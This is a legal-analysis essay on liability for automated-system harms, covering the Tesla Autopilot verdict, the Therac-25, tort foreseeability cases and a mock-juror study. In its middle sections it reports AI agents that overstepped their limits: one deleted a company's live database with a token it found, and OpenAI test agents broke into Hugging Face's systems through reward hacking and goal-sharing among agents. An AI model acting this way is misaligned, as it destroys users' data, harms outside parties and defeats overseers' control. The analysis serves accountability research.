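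The strikeouts are unusually strong evidence because Tesla's own system had recorded them. They show that the company could have identified drivers who repeatedly misused Autopilot, though they do not prove that anyone at Tesla had looked at McGee's record. The recall in December 2023 is weaker evidence. Tesla changed the system after federal regulators criticised its controls on driver attention, and one of the plaintiffs' experts thought the new version would probably have suspended McGee. That suggests what Tesla could have built, but the regulators' conclusions came too late to warn the company.

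In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's part came to more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). A driver can be mostly to blame for behaviour that the manufacturer should have expected, so the split does not mean that the jury considered McGee's conduct unforeseeable.

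Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

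### How misuse becomes a design problem

Uber and Tesla both asked a person to supervise a machine that usually worked without help. People do this badly, and the companies had reason to know it. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, acknowledged that highly automated systems can make drivers complacent because they seem reliable. A manufacturer that can expect some drivers to stop watching has to plan for inattention, as it does for rain or darkness.

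Florida law has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or "in a manner reasonably ...". Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Because both tests take foreseeable behaviour into account, proving that the driver misused the car does not by itself defeat the claim.

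Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, should ideally have stopped treatment when they saw "Malfunction 54", but the manufacturer, AECL, had made it likely that they would continue. The manual did not explain the message, the machine let them continue by pressing a single key, and frequent faults had taught them that continuing was normal.

Tesla's best reply is that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding with his foot on the accelerator while he searched for his phone. It made this argument in a motion asking Bloom to rule in its favour despite the verdict, or else to order a new trial (Tesla, 2025). McGee had admitted that it was his job to watch the road and that he would have had a clear view if he had looked up. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that drivers without Autopilot also drop their phones and that other people had run the same stop sign. One of them, Mary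 Cummings, accepted that it was speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone in a car without Autopilot.

Bloom answered that an accident can have several legal causes, and that the plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. McGee had also testified that he expected the car to stop for obstacles. I think the jury's conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, though a jury could also have reasonably decided the other way.

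A driver steering by hand at 62 mph cannot look down for long without noticing, so taking Autopilot away from McGee after his earlier strikeouts would probably have changed how he drove.

Tesla also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that model year, and Bloom allowed the jury to hear about the night-time tests. These tests are relevant to whether the car should have braked by itself, but not to the complaint about unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to the roads it was designed for. Tesla replied that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any comparable car with all the features they wanted. However, one of those features might have been enough.

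The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes a similar argument in support of Tesla. It stresses that the proposed features were not customary in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. But the statute refers to "scientific and technical knowledge", and an industry can know of a precaution before most companies adopt it.

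The brief is more persuasive about trade-offs. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind, a problem Uber tried to solve with its one-second delay. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads doesn't carry that risk. It could still lead to more deaths if Autopilot is safer than an unaided driver on the excluded roads, as Tesla has claimed, but the plaintiffs disputed its safety statistics.

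Tesla and the Chamber warn that large verdicts will discourage companies from introducing safety features, because any of them may embolden a few reckless drivers. Florida law does not require a foolproof product, and juries do not always blame the manufacturer. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had no control over how McGee used the car.

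The punitive damages are harder to defend than the finding of a defect. Florida allows them against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider them because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, despite the NTSB's warning and evidence that it could have. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the evidence indicated that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Tesla says *Banner* should control this case, but Bloom considered the evidence before her more fully developed.

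## Whether to call unexpected behaviour rogue or a design error

Boeing's engineers specified that MCAS should push an aircraft's nose down. Nobody specified that an AI agent should delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, but on 24 April 2026 an agent did so while working on a routine task. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) called it a "rogue AI agent". That label combines three claims:

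1. The system did something that nobody intended.
2. The cause lies in the system itself and not in how people built or deployed it.
3. Responsibility therefore moves away from those people.

The first claim can be true while the other two are false. AECL did not intend the Therac-25 overdoses, but its own staff wrote the program and left out the interlocks.

To test the first claim, an investigator should ask whether anyone intended the behaviour rather than the harm, because hardly anyone intends the harm. By that test, the claim is false of MCAS and true of the PocketOS agent.

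### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

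The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so the command deleted both in nine seconds. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data a few days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

Five questions help to classify an accident like this one:

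1. What was the system told?
2. What could it reach?
3. Had anyone seen such behaviour before?
4. What design would have prevented the harm?
5. Who could have changed that design?

Nobody told the agent to delete anything. Crane says that both Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own rules restricted destructive actions. But the rule that the agent later quoted prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a command to a cloud company. The agent clearly violated the rule's purpose, but whoever wrote the rule had left a gap.

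The agent's later explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence. The agent wrote it when Crane asked about the deletion, and a language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not it is accurate. The explanation is still useful as a lead, because in it the agent attributes the deletion to a guess that the command would affect only the staging environment. An investigator should look for signs of that guess in the log from before the deletion. If they are there, the agent was mistaken about what the command would do, much like the supervisor at Buncefield who probably had the wrong pipeline in mind.

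PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and that every token carried full powers. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the token as covering the whole account and accepts that customers needed more help choosing a token's scope. That suggests narrower tokens existed, though perhaps none limited to domains.

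In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa points out that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given. That is true of the software's permissions, but PocketOS had not given the agent this token for this job, only left it where the agent could find it. A builder who finds a key in a drawer and uses it to enter another flat does something wrong, and the person who left the key there was also careless.

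At least one similar loss had happened before. On 13 April a Railway customer tried to fix a fault by deleting a volume with the same command, chose the wrong one and lost a live database (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletions made through the website could be undone for 48 hours, but that the API bypassed this safeguard. When Crane reported his own loss 11 days later, Railway's chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Support staff apparently knew of a danger that the company's leadership did not. The customer's post describes an ordinary human mistake, so the hazard did not depend on AI.

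Crane also lists earlier failures by Cursor's agents. In one, the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. An investigator would need to check the original reports, because Crane had suffered a loss and had begun consulting lawyers.

A delay before deletion would have prevented most of the harm, and Railway had already built one for its website. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the accident, Abdelwahab describes how the website checked that the user was an administrator, emailed a warning and waited 48 hours. Abdelwahab blames accidental deletions on tools, not on users' lack of skill. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the accident, which shows that the change was practical.

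Crane puts more weight on the missing confirmation step. He wants one that an agent cannot complete by itself, but an agent could easily type the volume's name, which is his first example. Approval by text message would work better if the agent could not read the messages. A delay would also protect people who confirm a deletion because they wrongly believe they have chosen the right volume.

Several organisations could have changed the design.

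| Organisation | What it could have changed | What it knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token away from the agent and recent backups somewhere else | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| Railway | Added the delay to its API, offered narrower tokens and stored backups separately | Staff knew that the API bypassed the delay and that a customer had lost data |
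| Cursor | Blocked destructive commands to outside services until a person approved them | Earlier agents had ignored instructions, according to Crane |
| Anthropic | Trained the model to ask before taking irreversible actions | Unclear without its test results |

The first claim is therefore true of PocketOS and the second is false. The agent's readiness to act without asking was a cause, but the damage was so great only because of the token, the instant deletion and the location of the backups. Railway's omission is the hardest to excuse, because the company had recognised the danger on its website and left it in its API. PocketOS's position is weaker than Crane suggests, because it relied on backups whose main limitation was documented. Whether anyone owes damages is a separate question, and the contracts between these companies may limit liability.

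### Objections to the label

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About a week after OpenAI announced this, the law professor Kate Klonick argued that the lesson was that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, rather than that AI had gone rogue (Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). A company has a reason to prefer the rogue AI account, because a model too clever to contain sounds more impressive than a badly isolated test.

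In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) also object to "misaligned" and "autonomous". Their Princeton report on the incident, which the paper summarises, uses the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits, and its staff had seen warning signs weeks before the company stopped the tests. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue that starting an investigation with the model's behaviour risks building the company's defence for it.

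This is good advice about where to start, because an investigator can find out who approved a test, what access the agents had and who received an alert, using the same methods as at Texas City. Only the company can study the model closely, and even it may never find out exactly why the model did something.

Their account of causes is less convincing. They describe a model's outputs as "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". That is also true of any factory product, and it does not tell an investigator which decision to examine. If a model tends to look for ways around restrictions, the investigator needs to know that to decide which training records and test results to ask for.

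Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents. He compared them to a hammer, whose user should answer for what it does. He also claimed that in many incidents where companies said their systems had broken loose, the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it" (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

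Ferguson's claim fits some incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had told an early version of its model Mythos to try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and that the model had succeeded (Fortune, 2026). But in a case from May, OpenAI told a model to post test results to an internal Slack channel, and the model got around its restrictions and posted them to GitHub, an outside website (Fortune, 2026). The instructions do not explain the action in that case or at PocketOS.

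The Hugging Face incident is the most important test. OpenAI had told the agents to break into a particular piece of software, so Ferguson is right that hacking was part of the job. But OpenAI had not told them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes parts of the agents' written reasoning, including "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF." OpenAI concludes that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company benefits from that conclusion and chose which excerpts to publish, so outside investigators should check the complete logs. Still, the agents wrote these passages during the attack, so the passages are better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave afterwards.

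An audit trail could also falsely appear to confirm Ferguson's view. One of OpenAI's agents held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board that the agents had improvised, and the first went ahead. The log would record an agent following an instruction, but no person gave that instruction. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects that companies will need to log who authorised a task and with what permissions and limits. Those logs should also identify the source of every later instruction.

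Ferguson's conclusion that people remain responsible does not depend on the factual claim, and the claim weakens that conclusion. If a company is responsible because it told its tool to do something, it can escape responsibility by proving that it gave no such instruction. The hammer comparison has the same flaw, because the person using a hammer chooses what to hit.

As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson used a better test in his dissent from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he argued that such a provider is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. "Reason to know" is close to constructive knowledge. Applied to agents, the test would cover a company that ignored signs that its system might attack outsiders, even if nobody had ordered an attack.

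Human intention matters in some areas of law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. A company may therefore have a good defence to a hacking charge if it shows that nobody intended a break-in, but this does not answer a negligence claim, which concerns the care the company took.

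### The system's own tendencies as a cause

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack partly to four patterns in its models' behaviour. The agents cheated to get higher scores, which researchers call reward hacking. They kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and adopted goals from one another.

There is some evidence that agents that got stuck were driving the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) in the hacking test, but those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

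Access alone cannot explain that behaviour. An investigator who looked only at permissions would sensibly recommend closing the gaps in the network, but would miss that OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for looking for gaps. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents searched increasingly often for hidden files and for the code that scored them. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour.

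The system's tendencies were a real cause, but they came from training, so they were a design error and the second claim is false. The system's surroundings also mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, which OpenAI had not used in the original test.

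Rare behaviour can also become predictable when a company runs enough agents. Suppose that one run in 1,000 ends with an agent attacking something outside its task. A single run will probably be harmless, but a company that makes 10,000 independent runs should expect about ten attacks and is almost certain to get at least one. If better instructions cut the rate 100-fold, the chance of at least one attack falls to about 10 percent. In either case, the company cannot say which run will go wrong, but it can predict the total well enough to take precautions.

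In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) suggests that negligence and strict liability are probably both inadequate for truly autonomous robots, because foreseeability is central to tort law. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) summarise the reasoning in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*: a complicated robot and an unpredictable environment interact, with effects out of proportion to their causes, so people cannot foresee, in the sense the law requires, what the robot will do or what harm will follow.

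If Karnow is right, responsibility could disappear even though people built the machine. He treats this as a gap in the law, but the gap is narrower than a company might like. He did not regard the drones of the time as autonomous in this sense, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi confine the problem to certain kinds of machine learning. The gap also covers only harms that nobody could foresee even in general terms. Nobody could have predicted the exact events at PocketOS, but it was easy to foresee that an agent able to delete data might delete the wrong data. And as Abungu argues, developers choose to build systems they cannot fully interpret.

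Karnow's argument is a reminder that a design error is not necessarily careless. Training could give a model a harmful tendency that no reasonable test would reveal. The cause would still lie in how people built the system, but a claimant would struggle to prove negligence. An investigator who rejects the word "rogue" therefore knows whose decisions to examine, but still has to find out whether those decisions were reasonable.

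### Employee, animal or product

Lawyers often handle a new technology by comparing it to something familiar, and the choice of comparison can determine who pays when it causes harm. In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck treats existing machines as instruments of people or companies whom the law can hold accountable, but he thinks fully autonomous machines may be quite different.

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* explores this approach for machines. Holding an employer liable for an employee's fault can increase what the employer owes. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the jury put 19 percent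 of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two figures, which took the employer over the 60 percent threshold at which it could have to pay the other defendants' shares as well.

Comparing an agent to an employee helps outsiders such as Hugging Face, because a company could not defend itself by saying that its agent had broken the rules. However, employers are usually not liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing private ends instead of doing the job, and a company would no doubt describe a "rogue" agent that way. It is also unclear who employs an agent. If PocketOS was the employer, it would be liable to its customers for the lost bookings and would have no claim against Cursor or Anthropic on this basis, although those companies had far more influence over how the agent behaved.

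The law on animals comes closer to the idea of a system with tendencies of its own. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was unusually dangerous. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable even without that knowledge. Applying the dog rule to AI would make earlier incidents very important, because they could give the developer reason to know of a danger. But thousands of AI agents can run on the same model. If one of them attacks an outside system, the developer has learned something about all of them, so it would make little sense to require a separate warning for each. The comparison is also too generous to developers because, unlike a dog's owner, they designed the system.

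Bertolini (2016), in *Robots as Products*, favours the third comparison. The risk-utility test for a defective design is close to the fourth of the five questions, and product law does not reduce a maker's liability because its product acts independently. This comparison probably fits a developer or a company like Cursor best. It works less well for the customer, who decides what instructions and access an agent gets. Unlike a toaster, which is much the same product in every kitchen, an agent becomes far more dangerous when it has a token that can delete a database.

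The PocketOS case needs more than one comparison. Product liability law suits the design of Cursor and perhaps of Railway's API, while ordinary negligence suits PocketOS's decision to leave the token in a file. The rule about animals is useful mainly because it gives a reason to find out what each company had already seen.

### Where mock jurors put the blame

Courts do not accept an AI system as a defendant, but jurors may still blame one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm, involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data much like the one at PocketOS.

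Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned some of the legal rules that turn these percentages into payments and gave a third answer. Learning these rules rarely led them to move a party's share across a threshold that would change who had to pay.

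Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36 percent) put some fault on the AI in at least one. The AI received some fault in 37 percent of the answers about the lost data but only 10 percent of those about the weight-loss plan. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for the lost data and the company behind it none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Calling an AI "rogue" relies on the same reasoning, that the company was not involved because the AI did something unexpected.

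When participants could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted its share of the blame to someone other than the company. Three people who judged the manuscript story gave identical answers at first but gave different answers later.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
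| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B spread it roughly in proportion to the existing shares. Participant C reduced the company's share and raised the other two. If the damages were $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $90,000 under A's allocation, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

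Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. Under the standard that the company should absorb all of the AI's share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent). Under the standard that a proportional split like B's is acceptable, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The lower figure is more convincing evidence of a problem, because American courts commonly divide the share of a party that cannot pay among the others in proportion to their fault.

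Even the lower figure may be too high. The study had no comparison group that simply answered the same question twice, so some of the changes could be second thoughts unrelated to the AI. Participants also decided alone, without hearing from lawyers. The researchers did not vary how they described the AI, so the experiment cannot show that calling a system "rogue" makes jurors more lenient towards its maker.

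One result casts some doubt on Ferguson's argument. Participants who attributed more planning, self-control or feeling to the AI systems they used in daily life were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The two correlations were about 0.1, and neither differed clearly from zero. People may blame a machine because it was the last thing to act before the harm. If so, reminding jurors that it has no will of its own may not change much.

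The researchers propose letting victims collect all the damages they are owed from any one defendant who carelessly deployed or used generative AI. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but the victim in C's version of the manuscript case would still lose $15,000 because C had raised the victim's own share of the fault.

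## How precisely the harm had to be foreseeable

The PocketOS accident was easy to foresee if it is described broadly, as an AI agent deleting the wrong data, but not if it is described in detail. Claimants usually prefer the broad description and defendants the detailed one, and the court's choice between them often decides the case.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software makes 20,000 decisions a year and wrongly postpones an urgent patient once in every 1,000, and that it can make this mistake in 200 equally likely ways. The hospital should expect 20 of these mistakes a year, but each particular way of making the mistake will come up only about once in ten years. After an accident, the software's maker can truthfully say that this exact failure was very unlikely, though the same is true of each of the other 199.

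### Four leading cases

In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1928), railway guards made a passenger drop a small parcel wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over some scales farther along the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." He accepted that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel, but saw nothing that would have warned them of danger to someone standing where Palsgraf was.

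Cardozo was less strict about detail than his reputation suggests. He said a defendant need not have foreseen the "particular method" of an accident if the possibility of one was clear. The railway won because a careful guard would have seen no danger of any kind to Palsgraf. The court later refused to reopen the case, holding in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928) that she would have lost even if she had been standing somewhat closer.

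Andrews, dissenting, started the prediction later, from the explosion. He doubted that most people would expect a dropped parcel to hurt someone many feet away. But he also asked what would naturally follow "given such an explosion as here", and thought that an injury to someone 25 or 30 feet away was very likely. This takes the explosion for granted, though it was the only surprising event. A claimant could do the same with an AI agent by asking what harm was foreseeable once the agent had begun attacking another company. Andrews did admit that courts stop tracing consequences at some point because of "practical politics", not logic.

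Cardozo left open whether someone who was careless towards the claimant had to pay for every consequence, however extraordinary. English judges had said yes in the 1921 *Polemis* case, in which a falling plank caused a fire that destroyed a ship. Andrews agreed with them. The Privy Council, the court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*.

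The *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where Morts Dock was repairing another ship. The works manager stopped the welding, but let it resume after making inquiries. Hot metal then fell on floating cotton waste and set the oil alight, and the wharf burned. The *Wagon Mound*'s charterers had been careless. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf, as it had before the fire, but the trial judge found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

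The charterers therefore did not have to pay for the fire. In the Privy Council's decision in *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v Morts Dock & Engineering Co. Ltd* (1961), Viscount Simonds thought it unjust to make someone pay for grave, unforeseeable damage when their slight carelessness threatened only trivial damage. The result depended heavily on the finding about the oil, and different evidence about the same fire led to the opposite result in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*.

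In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one boy fell in and was badly burned. According to Quimbee's *Hughes v. Lord Advocate*, the trial court accepted that burns were foreseeable but rejected the claim because this way of getting burned was not. The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Reid reasoned that a known source of danger had injured the boy, and that the unexpected way it happened was no defence.

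Nine months later, the England and Wales Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Someone at a factory had knocked an asbestos-cement lid into a vat of extremely hot molten liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the heat caused a chemical change in the lid, and the vat erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Nobody at the factory knew, or could have been expected to know, that such a lid could cause an eruption. Doughty argued that burns from hot liquid were foreseeable and that, as in *Hughes*, only the way they happened was unusual. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, treated the eruption as a separate danger from a splash.

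Each result looks less secure if someone describes the harm differently.

| Case | Danger that a careful person would have seen | What happened | Result | Description that would have helped the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Palsgraf* | The passenger falls or his parcel breaks | Fireworks explode and scales fall on a bystander | Not liable | Injury to someone on the platform |
| *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* | Oil fouls nearby property | Oil catches fire and burns the wharf | Not liable | Damage to the wharf from spilled oil |
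| *Hughes* | A child falls into the hole or is burned by a lamp | Paraffin vapour explodes and burns a boy | Liable | An explosion of paraffin vapour |
| *Doughty* | Hot liquid splashes someone | The lid reacts and the vat erupts | Not liable | Burns from hot liquid after the lid fell in |

Under *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* and the two later cases, the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen or how bad it would be.

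Deciding what counts as a kind of harm is difficult, and *Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to reconcile on this point. In both, a familiar source of heat burned someone through an explosion nobody expected. What people knew probably best explains the difference. Everyone knew that a paraffin lamp could burn a child, but nobody had reason to think the lid was dangerous once the splash was over. Developers of AI agents will want to rely on *Doughty*, but its facts don't suit them well, because they know their products sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted.

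In the Buncefield case, a judge following *Hughes* could have treated the unexpectedly large explosion as another way for spilled petrol to burn, while a judge following *Doughty* could have called it a separate danger. The judge did not have to choose, because by the trial Total was disputing only the more distant blast damage. That dispute was about the extent of the harm, on which the rule gives a defendant little room to argue.

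### The risk standard

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* replaces the test of whether the injury was foreseeable with a "risk standard", under which a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless.

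The *Restatement* gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the broken toe is outside the scope of liability, even though it is foreseeable that a heavy object could fall on a foot.

In most negligence cases the two tests give the same answer, because the risks that make conduct careless are the foreseeable ones. The risk standard has the advantage of holding the claimant to one account of the danger. To prove breach, the claimant has to say what the defendant should have guarded against, and the court can then ask whether that is what happened.

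The court still has to decide how broadly to describe the risk. Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that the *Restatement* leaves this to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts, usually a jury.

### One accident at four levels of detail

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critical heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. If the patient's estate sues the developer, the parties could describe the harm in at least four ways.

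| Level | Description | Who would argue for it | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI agent causes a physical injury | The estate, especially on duty | Almost certainly |
| 2 | A scheduling agent ranks an urgent patient too low, and the delay harms the patient | The estate, on breach and scope of liability | Very probably, given the agent's job |
| 3 | The agent ranks a heart patient too low because it misreads how this hospital's records mark urgency | Either side, depending on the test results | Only if the developer knew, or should have known, that records vary in this way |
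| 4 | A new interaction between the agent's planning and that day's data moves this patient below less urgent ones | The developer | Almost certainly not |

A court does best to ask which precaution the estate says was missing, and how much the developer needed to foresee to take it. Suppose the estate says that the agent should never have been able to postpone an urgent operation without a doctor's approval. A developer who foresaw the danger at level 2 had enough reason to require that approval, which would protect the patient whatever caused the agent's mistake. The details at levels 3 and 4 then don't affect whether the harm was foreseeable.

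If the estate complains instead that the developer should have tested the agent on this hospital's records, level 3 matters. The court would need to know whether other hospitals had reported similar errors, or whether anyone had told the developer how the records worked. Level 4 is too detailed for either claim, since nobody plans precautions for one patient on one day. Level 1 is too general, because a developer who knows only that someone might get hurt can't identify any particular precaution except keeping the agent off the market.

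A court should also ask whether anyone could have written the description before the accident. A hazard analysis that lists "urgent patient scheduled too late" is good evidence for level 2. If the only document that describes the danger in the claimant's terms is an expert report written for the trial, the claimant may have fitted the description to the outcome. A defendant may do the same by adding details until the accident looks unique.

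People can foresee harm more specifically as they gain experience. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Nobody could have predicted the names of the cases, and lawyers in early disputes of this kind often said they had not known an AI could invent one. Guidance from the American Bar Association and state bars has since made that excuse much weaker.

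Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) go further in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, arguing that such inventions are a "foreseeable engineering risk" because a model can cross a calculable threshold between correct and false output. Their calculation uses a drastically simplified model and numbers chosen to illustrate a legal brief, so it does not show that anyone could predict when a real system will invent a case. A lawyer can catch invented cases without predicting them, by checking every citation.

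### Abungu's case for broad categories

Abungu wants judges to use something like level 1 when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, and to leave the details to the jury. The argument starts with what computer scientists call abstraction, in which engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related, and ignore everything else. For example, the designer of a coffee machine thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the water comes from.

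Abungu argues that AI developers make the same sort of choice when they let a training algorithm find whatever rules produce the most accurate results, without designing for people to understand those rules. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own ways of earning it, so they cannot say how it will handle every situation. On this view, a developer who pleads that an agent was unpredictable is relying on unpredictability that resulted from the developer's own decisions. Abungu compares this to cases in which American courts have shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct deprived the claimant of evidence.

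Abungu answers three objections:

- **Opacity is unavoidable in a system this complex.** Abungu replies that developers chose the complexity, and could have paid more attention to known risks when they did.
- **Companies already spend heavily on making models easier to interpret.** Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem after the fact, with performance still coming first.
- **The whole industry builds AI this way.** Abungu replies that courts have often found an industry's customary practice careless.

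The reply about custom is the strongest in law, and the one about complexity is the weakest, since developers had no equally capable transparent design to choose. But the case for a duty doesn't really depend on opacity. A developer that supplies an agent for scheduling surgery can foresee that its mistakes may injure patients, whether or not engineers can read all of its reasoning.

Abungu's proposal would change nothing in Oregon, where courts practically assume foreseeability at the duty stage. It would matter more in Iowa and Nebraska, where courts presume a duty but let public policy defeat it. In those states, the developer in the hospital case might argue that AI-assisted healthcare is too valuable to burden with open-ended obligations. Abungu would accept such arguments only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.

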